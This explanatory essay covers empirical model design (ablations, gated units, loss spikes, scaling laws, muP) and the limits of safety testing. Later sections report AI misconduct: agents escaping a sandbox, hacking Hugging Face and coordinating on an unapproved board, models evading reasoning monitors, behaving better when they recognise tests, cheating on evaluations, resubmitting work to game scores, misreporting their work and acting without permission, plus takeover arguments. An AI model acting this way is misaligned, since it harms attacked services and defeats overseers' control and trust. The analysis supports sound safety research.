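Developers can't try every possible design for a large model. Twenty yes-or-no choices give over a million combinations, and no company can train a million large models. Hugging Face says its SmolLM3 team instead started from a design that already worked, changed one thing, trained a small model and compared the results. The team kept a change only if it improved the model or brought some other benefit, such as using less memory, without doing much harm. Each change it kept became part of the baseline for the next test. Testing 20 choices this way takes about 20 comparisons, though it can miss two changes that each do harm alone but help together.

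A typical test trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. This took a day and a half on eight GPUs, or about 300 GPU-hours. For other tests, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final amount. The team ran more than 100 of these ablations, which used 42% as much computing as the main run. Larger models have to be tested using smaller ones. Some tests for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, used a model with 3 billion.

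Reasoning alone often gives the wrong answer. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though one might expect the papers to be excellent training text. This may be because academics write in such a narrow style. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that harms a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

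Developers probably adopt some useless changes as well, though a recipe can work very well even if some of its steps do nothing. If a team tests 100 changes that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, it will adopt about five of them. Other companies may then copy the design. Qwen's developers started from Llama's architecture, and Kimi K2's developers started from DeepSeek-V3's.

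### "Divine benevolence"

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. Many now contain a part that its inventor openly declined to explain. This part, called a gated unit, multiplies an ordinary unit's output, max(0, w · x), by a second weighted sum:

gated unit = max(0, w · x) × (p · x)

Here x is the list of inputs, and w and p are lists of weights. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several versions with different curves in place of max(0, …). Each gated unit needs more weights, so he used a third fewer units to keep the networks the same size. The table shows the error on new text.

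| Unit | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (ReLU) | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| Ordinary, smoother curve (GELU) | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Gated (ReGLU) | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| Gated, smoother curve (GEGLU) | 1.942 | 1.633 |
| Gated, another curve (SwiGLU) | 1.944 | 1.636 |

Repeated short runs of the ordinary network differed by only about 0.005, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Shazeer did not explain why these designs work, and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

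That was a joke, but he had good evidence that the units worked, and others checked it. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested many proposed changes under the same conditions. The GEGLU version reduced the final error from 1.865 to 1.807. Several other changes, including the Evolved Transformer, increased it. SwiGLU is now common in openly published models.

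A possible explanation arrived six years after Shazeer's paper. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, analysed how fast gradient descent reduces the error. They looked at networks with two layers. The error can be pictured as the height of the ground in a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently. The steps have to be small enough not to overshoot on the steep sides, so progress along the floor is slow. The condition number κ is the ratio of the greatest steepness to the smallest, and it limits the error after t steps:

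error after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × error at the start

Reducing the error to 1% of its starting value can take 459 steps when κ = 100, but takes at most 44 when κ = 10. Lyu and colleagues showed that gating lowers κ. Roughly, gating multiplies the influence that training on one example has on another by their similarity. For unrelated examples of 100 random numbers each, this factor is typically about 0.1, so learning one example disturbs the others less.

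If they are right, gated units make training faster but don't otherwise help a model with text it hasn't seen. Lyu and colleagues found signs of this in real networks, including the small language model GPT-2. Shazeer's figures are also consistent with it, because each gated unit's advantage was a little smaller after the longer training. But the proof assumes random inputs and weights that barely change during training. Simon and colleagues point out that networks in this regime don't learn new internal features, though real networks do. This is still only a candidate explanation, and developers had adopted gated units long before it existed.

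### When the error jumps

During large training runs, the error sometimes jumps suddenly, which is called a loss spike. According to *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the most widely adopted remedy is to go back to a saved copy of the parameters and skip the data around the spike.

When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that it described in 2022, the error spiked about 20 times. Each time, the team restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of text, and the spike did not return. The spikes must have come from some combination of the text and the state of the parameters, because training on the same batches from a different saved copy of the model caused no spike. The remedy worked even though nobody knew which combinations to avoid.

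Huang and colleagues studied models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and found many small bumps in the error during training. At these bumps, the gradients, which are the slopes that training follows, were sometimes 1,000 times their usual size. Setting the most extreme ones to zero produced a better model, so those gradients had been making training worse.

The researchers could explain why the damage lasts. Adam, a very common training procedure, keeps a running average of recent slopes and another of their squares, and takes smaller steps when the average of squares is high. With the usual settings, an extreme slope loses 10% of its weight in the first average at every step, so less than 1% remains after 50 steps. In the average of squares it loses only 0.1% per step, so 82% remains after 200 steps. One bad step can therefore make hundreds of later steps too small. The researchers'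 procedure, SPAM, shrinks extreme slopes and regularly resets both averages, but this doesn't explain where the extreme slopes come from.

Many developers suspect that junk in the training text, such as long strings of random characters, makes training diverge. Zhang, Garg and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (ICLR 2026). They added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random starting points for each setting. To exclude quick spikes like PaLM's, they counted a run as diverged only if its error stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value for at least 600 steps.

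None of the runs on clean text diverged. With a 540-million-parameter model, none diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, but all 20 did when 70% were. Noise made from only five tokens caused far more runs to diverge than noise drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000, which may be why an earlier study that used the full vocabulary found noise fairly harmless. The choice of the five tokens made little difference.

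Models with more layers also failed more often, while making the layers wider had little effect. A 35-layer model diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%) when only 5% of its tokens were noise. If noise made no difference, three failures among 40 runs, half of them with noise, would all fall in the noisy half about one time in nine, so the overall trend is better evidence than this single figure. The researchers also adjusted the learning rate for width but not for depth, which might explain part of the difference between the two.

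They then looked for a way to tell noise from another common cause, a learning rate that is too high. Attention scores every earlier token for its influence on the current one:

score = q · k / √d

Here q and k are lists of d numbers, with q computed from the current token and k from the earlier one. In the settings where noise caused failures, the highest scores were between about 1,800 and 4,000. Where the learning rate caused them, the highest scores exceeded 4,000. Both ranges are extreme, since a token that scores just 10 points higher than another has about 22,000 times as much influence.

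The scores grew because the numbers in the vectors q and k got larger. An existing technique, QK-layernorm, rescales both vectors to a fixed length. With d = 128, this limits the score to √128, or about 11, before any scaling that the model learns. QK-layernorm prevented every failure, even at 70% noise, although models trained on clean text were still better.

This is well beyond blind search. Zhang and colleagues deliberately changed a suspected cause, found a measurement that distinguishes it from a rival cause, and tested a fix that they could partly explain. They did not find out why repeated junk makes q and k grow. Their runs also covered only about 5 billion tokens, whereas frontier models train on trillions, and real training text is unlikely to be half noise.

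### A formula for the error

Small experiments are most useful when developers know how to extrapolate from them. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average error per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and the amount of text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

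DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it an error of 1.99. A model with a quarter of the parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would need roughly the same amount of computing. Its smaller size raises the second term from 0.05 to 0.08, but the extra text lowers the third from 0.25 to 0.16, so the predicted error is 1.94. DeepMind trained this model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests, scoring 68% against 60% on a broad test of academic knowledge. Until then, many developers had built models too large for the amount of text they used.

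This was a real prediction, but it came from a pattern in earlier results rather than from a theory. Formulas that describe such patterns are known as scaling laws, and their constants can be wrong. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found problems with DeepMind's fit. With their corrected constants, the predicted advantage for Chinchilla is less than half as large. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents a and b from the data and the architecture. They compare such regularities to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

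Predicting the error is also different from predicting what a model can do, because a steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has to get all of them right. If its success rate per step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

A model can gain an ability with almost no change in its average error. If one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's error on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5, the overall error falls by just 0.0025. Hugging Face also cautions that training on Wikipedia gives a lower error than training on web pages, because its text is easier to predict, but doesn't necessarily make the model more capable. Developers can sometimes extrapolate test scores as well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming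 problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Such predictions still require a test for the ability, and nobody was measuring how often a model would mention goblins.

### A learning rate calculated in advance

The best example of design from theory concerns the learning rate. A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Before training, the weights are random, so many of the products cancel out. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up. If each input is about 1 and each weight changes by 0.001, the total changes by about 1 in a unit with 1,000 inputs and by about 10 in a unit with 10,000. A learning rate that suits the smaller network is therefore too large for the wider one, and the developer has to divide it by 10 to keep the change at about 1.

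Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out rules like this for all the parts of a network. They looked for settings that would let an infinitely wide network keep learning new features without its numbers growing out of control, and called the result the maximal update parametrisation, or muP. Under muP, the best learning rate for a small model, rescaled by the rules, should also be the best for a large one.

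Yang and others then tested the prediction. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as transformers got wider, but with muP it stayed nearly the same. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took only 7% as much computing as training the large model once. Zhang and colleagues used muP to set the learning rates for their noise experiments.

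Even here, someone still has to find a good learning rate for the small model by trying several. The theory then describes how that rate should change with width. The proof is for infinitely wide networks, and according to Simon and colleagues it doesn't fully explain why the method already works so well at ordinary widths.

Researchers have had similar success in explaining why training often runs close to the edge of instability. Suppose the error is ½sw², where w is a single parameter and s measures how sharply the error curves. One training step with learning rate η changes w to

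(1 − ηs) × w

As long as s is below 2/η, w shrinks towards zero. Above that, w jumps across zero and lands further away each time, like a thermostat that corrects by more than twice the difference. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the sharpness of real networks rose to about 2/η and stayed there, and training did not fail. Researchers have since explained that it stays there because the jumps push the network towards less sharply curved regions, but they can explain the initial rise only for very simple networks.

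Simon and colleagues think these results point to a coming "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that would do for AI what physics does for engineering. Their case is persuasive for quantities such as the error, the sharpness and the best learning rate. They do not expect the theory to describe everything, and they think it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from interpretability. A developer who relied on the theory alone could therefore be unable to explain why a chatbot mentions goblins.

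### Alchemy

Researchers had argued about this in public years before. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at the field's largest conference for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. In his speech, he said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked, since alchemists had helped develop metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He didn't mind alchemy in photo-sharing apps, but he wanted something more reliable in systems that affect health care and public debate. He asked his colleagues for simple experiments and theorems to show why their methods work.

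One of Rahimi's targets was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the activations inside a network. Its inventors believed it helps by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, and Rahimi complained that people repeated this without evidence. The following year, researchers at MIT added noise to make the distributions unstable again, and their networks still trained well, so the usual explanation was probably wrong.

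Yann LeCun of Facebook replied that the comparison was insulting and mistaken. He argued that engineers usually build things first and understand them later, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. In his view, researchers had already lost more than a decade by neglecting neural networks, which worked but lacked a satisfying theory.

LeCun's warning is a good one, but Rahimi hadn't asked anyone to stop using methods they couldn't explain. His request for simple experiments is compatible with LeCun's history, and the MIT study shows that such experiments can be useful and need few resources. LeCun's examples are also all technologies that succeeded. They leave out failures such as making gold from lead, which never acquired a theory because it didn't work. Theory also sometimes comes first. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone had produced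 them on purpose.

### Steam engines and pills

The steam engine fits LeCun's account well. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. But even without a theory of heat, engineers could sometimes work out why an engine performed badly. In the 1760s James Watt measured how much steam a small Newcomen engine used and found that most of it was wasted reheating a cylinder the engine had just cooled. He added a separate container for cooling the steam.

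The later theory told engineers something that tinkering could not. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most this share of the heat into work:

1 − T₂/T₁

A steam engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C can turn at most 21% of its heat into work (1 − 293/373). Better valves can't raise that limit, so an engineer who wants more has to use hotter steam. Developers of language models have no comparable formula for what a given method can achieve.

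Meanwhile, boilers exploded and killed many people. In 1852 the United States passed a law requiring inspectors to test the boilers of passenger steamboats under pressure, and engineers and pilots to hold licences. Inspectors filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure above its normal working level. If the boiler held, it had a known safety margin, and nobody had to explain the nature of heat to establish that.

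The history of medicine is similar. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but it was 1971 before John Vane showed that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins. A 1938 US law, passed after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, requires companies to show that a new drug is safe. A 1962 law, passed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, also requires them to show in controlled trials that the drug is effective. Neither law requires a company to know how a drug works.

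In 1998 the US regulator approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, on strict conditions that included pregnancy tests and contraception. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it causes birth defects until 2010. For those 12 years, doctors used the drug knowing that it was extremely dangerous to unborn children but not how it harmed them.

LeCun is right that people can build useful things before they understand them, but his examples don't show that it is safe to sell those things freely in the meantime. In place of an explanation, regulators used pressure tests, controlled trials, licences, restrictions on use and the power to withdraw a product, and they usually introduced these only after people had died. These measures also relied on the product staying much the same. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, but a company may replace a language model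 within months, and its customers keep finding new uses for it.

### 1,601 methods

AI systems can now do much of this searching themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included flattery, deception, made-up claims and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training).

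For each behaviour, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the results so far, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper that the agent could not change afterwards. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and an evaluator that the agent couldn't influence scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents shared their code and scores, then repeated the process.

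The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 achieves half of the possible improvement, a share of 0.5. The evaluator combined the shares from the tests using a geometric mean, which lowers the total when results are uneven. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a single test without improvement reduces the total to zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying answers from Claude or any larger model.

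The best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, according to Anthropic's summary. Each was the best of roughly 150, so its score overstates how good it is. If 150 equally good methods had a true score of 0.50, and chance typically moved each result by 0.05, the highest result would be around 0.63. Chen and colleagues therefore also used tests on which the agents had not been trying to improve their scores. The leading method beat the original model on a hidden test for all ten behaviours. Selected methods also mostly did better in longer simulated conversations, and they still helped in models up to 4.7 times as large.

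According to Anthropic's summary, the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the study itself describes them only as "largely preserving" capabilities. Methods were rejected only if they clearly lowered the score on one of three tests, of general knowledge, maths and following instructions, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

The agents relied heavily on published methods rather than searching blindly, and 98% of their proposals against flattery had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers. The result for flattery fell from 29% to 21% without the literature survey and from 23% to 17% without the shared results, although each comparison rests on single runs. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, including 26 in which the agent resubmitted a method unchanged, hoping for a better score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard.

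Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents had dozens of attempts, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of repeated attempts than for who has better ideas. New agents that started from the human ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own starting point, which suggests that the first idea matters less than the testing and revision that follow.

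The agent wrote down its motivation for each method before seeing the result, so it could not invent a reason later. This is better practice than in much human research. A good score shows that a method works, but it doesn't show that the stated reason is correct. In its work on flattery, for example, Claude used activation steering to produce cleaner training answers. To test whether the steering made the difference, a researcher would have to train another copy of the model on the same number of answers written without steering.

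The agents' methods also became more complicated over time. More complicated methods scored higher overall, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. Some of the added parts probably do nothing, like the useless steps a human team might keep after 100 ablations. The study still found some broader patterns. For example, adding more training examples didn't raise the scores.

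In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version achieved 65% of the possible improvement with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for this measure, while Anthropic's full training also has to address behaviour outside the ten categories.

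The agents did not need explanations because bad ideas got bad scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research where no such score exists, automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such research. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them, and an agent trying to prevent them would have to rely on its written reasons alone.

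## Whether control shown in tests holds outside them

A developer sends her chatbot 10,000 requests for malicious software, and it refuses every one. Judging how strongly this suggests that it will keep refusing after release requires a short calculation and an assumption about what users will ask.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the unknown chance that the chatbot helps with a single request. If the results are independent, so that one refusal makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of n refusals in a row is

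(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, a run of 10,000 refusals would happen about once in 22,000 attempts, so the developer can rule that rate out. With p at 0.001%, it would happen 90% of the time, so she can't. The usual convention puts the limit where a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

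p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 10,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on the chatbot's failure rate. If people then use the chatbot in the same way a billion times, up to 300,000 failures would be consistent with the test results. There may be far fewer, or none, but we can't tell from the test. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

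A single failure among the 10,000 trials would raise the limit only to about 4.7 in 10,000. But a developer who sees one will probably retrain the model until it passes. If she then reports 10,000 trials without a failure on the same requests, the rule no longer applies, because she has fitted the model to the test.

Independence is also hard to achieve. If she made her 10,000 requests by rewording each of 100 originals 100 times, and the chatbot treats all versions of an original alike, she has only 100 independent trials. The limit on the failure rate is then 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

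### Use that does not resemble the tests

The calculation also assumes that requests in use come from the same mixture as those in the test. Suppose 0.1% of use is of a kind nobody tested, and the chatbot fails 10% of the time there. The overall failure rate is

0.999 × p + 0.001 × 0.10

Even if p is zero, this comes to 0.01%, or 100,000 failures in a billion uses, and another million trials of the old kind would reveal none of them.

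Customers connect frontier models to new tools and give them tasks that the test writers didn't anticipate. Tests can also miss some dangerous inputs because they are rare. If one request in ten million gets past the refusals, a test of 10,000 requests will almost certainly include none of these. But an attacker can search for one and make it common by posting it online.

A new model may also behave differently where its predecessors behaved well. OpenAI reports that when earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model, which can work on a task for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). The same persistence helped it find a better way to lower the learning rate when training a small language model in one internal evaluation. The earlier models may have behaved well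 partly because they gave up early.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that a task is probably a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

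In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers usually measure this awareness from the model's written reasoning, which may include remarks that a situation looks artificial. The two organisations also found evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't.

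Recognising tests can greatly raise the limit that the rule of three gives. Suppose the chatbot recognises 90% of the 10,000 requests as tests and always refuses those. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it treats real users, so the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or up to 3 million failures in a billion uses. If the model's output shows which requests it identified as likely tests, the developer can set those trials aside and use the rest. Otherwise, she can't know how many useful trials she has. In either case, she can't assume that the unrecognised trials are typical, since the most alarming scenarios may be the easiest to recognise.

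Newer models have not reversed the trend. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi goes beyond the evidence in concluding that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course, since a model can mention the possibility of a test and then behave as it would have anyway. A model that always suspects a test, even in real use, might always behave well, but the developer would be relying on a mistake that the model could stop making if it had good enough information about its surroundings.

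Developers can make tests more like real use, for instance by having a new model continue recorded conversations with real users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes simulated deployment and monitoring during real use alongside fixed sets of test questions. Recorded conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they contain only what people asked an older model, so they can't include tasks that people will attempt only once the new model makes them possible.

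### A measurement that depended on the scoring

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without help, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on the test tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

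| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest ability, but the low figure it produces may be the wrong one for judging what a model could do if it ignored instructions.

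METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly open. OpenAI had detected and shared several incidents, which suggested that it would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

This sounds as if no result could ever satisfy METR, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that her new model is well behaved and that it hides its faults. A well-behaved model passes her test 99% of the time, and a model that hides its faults passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is well behaved is

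0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

She has learned almost nothing from the test. She needs evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as how she trained the model. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, the model may have learned to leave it out. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's policy of not training against the written reasoning. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises assessors to study a company's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse problems.

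METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a total of six days that two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent working at OpenAI. It reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which they coordinated over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Because the agents influenced each other, they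 were not independent trials, and even a very large number of tests on single agents could have missed what they did as a group.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

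On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In July, however, the delay was in detecting the problem.

OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the September incident. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and continued tasks without asking permission. Internal tests had shown it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects.

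So OpenAI controlled the release of a model whose behaviour it had not fully controlled. The tests helped. A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well, so evaluation awareness mostly casts doubt on good results. Bad results are harder to dismiss, although an artificial scenario can also provoke behaviour that would seldom occur in use. The decision may have been relatively easy, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a delay threatened its survival.

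OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found some, including through previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is a narrower claim than saying that no route exists. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations have not verified this. By then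 the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one of those that had stopped GPT-6.1. The published comparison doesn't show how serious either fault was, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

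### Trust based on a record

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave the best-known defence of trusting opaque systems. They accept that computer simulations are opaque in Humphreys's sense, but argue that a scientist can be justified in believing a reliable simulation's results without being able to follow its steps. Their position, computational reliabilism, builds on the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs.

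She still needs grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. Robustness analysis tests whether different models or assumptions lead to the same result.

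These grounds work well for some uses of opaque models. An astronomer has good reason to trust a program that sorts galaxies by shape, because she can compare thousands of its answers with those of experts and next month's photographs will probably resemble last month's. The grounds for trusting a frontier model working as an agent are much weaker. There are no equations to check it against, it may have been in use for only a few months, and nobody knows the right answer to many of its tasks.

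It is also unclear which process the record belongs to. Philosophers call this old difficulty for reliabilism the generality problem. "This model answering arithmetic questions", "this company's models using tools" and "language models" can all describe the process behind the same answer, but each has a different record. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025, the product kept its name, but its earlier record was a poor guide to how much it would flatter people. A defender of Durán and Formanek can correctly reply that reliability always belongs to a process under stated conditions, but this reply again assumes, as the rule of three does, that the conditions stay the same.

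### Ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of AI much as they have kept control of other powerful technologies. They expect safety requirements, regulation and old habits to make organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which would leave time to find and correct problems. They also think companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since customers don't want a system that ignores their instructions.

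Their other main premise is that control doesn't have to come from the model. Engineers in other fields use audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each component may access. A model often can't judge whether an answer is harmful, because the same polite request to click on a link could come from a bank or a fraudster. The email provider that filters the message, or the bank that blocks the payment, may be better placed to stop the fraud.

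Several safeguards together can be much stronger than any one of them. If each of three safeguards fails once in 100 attempts, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together only once in a million attempts. But if a single weakness defeats all three once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together about a thousand times as often. An agent that can escape its sandbox and hide its actions from the monitor would create such a weakness.

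The events of 2026 support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The damage was limited, the companies made repairs, and outsiders investigated. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that sandboxes alone are not enough, which fits the case for several layers of protection. But the events also weaken the premise about slow adoption. The agents were inside the company that made them, and AI developers give new models access to code and internal systems well before a cautious hospital or bank would. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that developers should adopt the caution of those industries, but their argument would then depend on a change that has only begun.

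### An error that nobody can repair

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Their argument is roughly that training produces systems with aims that nobody chose and nobody can read, and that developers can test these systems only while they are too weak to overpower people. A system that could overpower people would be in a new situation, they say, where its earlier good behaviour might not continue. If it misbehaved then, nobody could repair the mistake and try again.

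Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they can't send a mechanic after it, and some probes have failed because of mistakes that would have been trivial to fix on Earth. These engineers also understood their machines far better than anyone understands a frontier model. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should stop trying to build AI more capable than people.

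The rule of three supports one step of this argument. If the dangerous situation differs from every tested one, no number of clean trials puts an upper limit on the failure rate there. To show that the rate is high, they also need their claim about the aims that training produces, and the evidence for that claim is much less certain. Models do learn unintended habits and sometimes hide misbehaviour, but these fall far short of a settled aim that would lead a model to kill everyone.

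Critics also dispute that the change will be sudden. They argue that if models become more capable gradually, failures like the one in July will come early enough for people to correct them. Developers could also use weaker, better-tested models to monitor stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that repairs after small failures mainly remove the faults that people can see. METR, which doesn't share their forecast, has a similar worry about models that learn to evade detection. How much the July attack supports either side depends on whether OpenAI's repairs changed what the agents are inclined to do or only closed the routes they used. The resumption of training is mostly evidence about whether those routes were closed.

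Narayanan and Kapoor largely reject the premise that a single error could be beyond repair, because they don't expect AI systems to gain that much power. More tests of current models would not resolve this disagreement, which is about how much power people will give to future ones. But even if the book's forecast is wrong, a good test record is not enough to rule out an outcome that must not happen even once, so the developer needs some other reason to expect safety.

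### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to supply such reasons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use such arguments. A safety case must include the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion, which a table of test scores does not, so critics can challenge each step.

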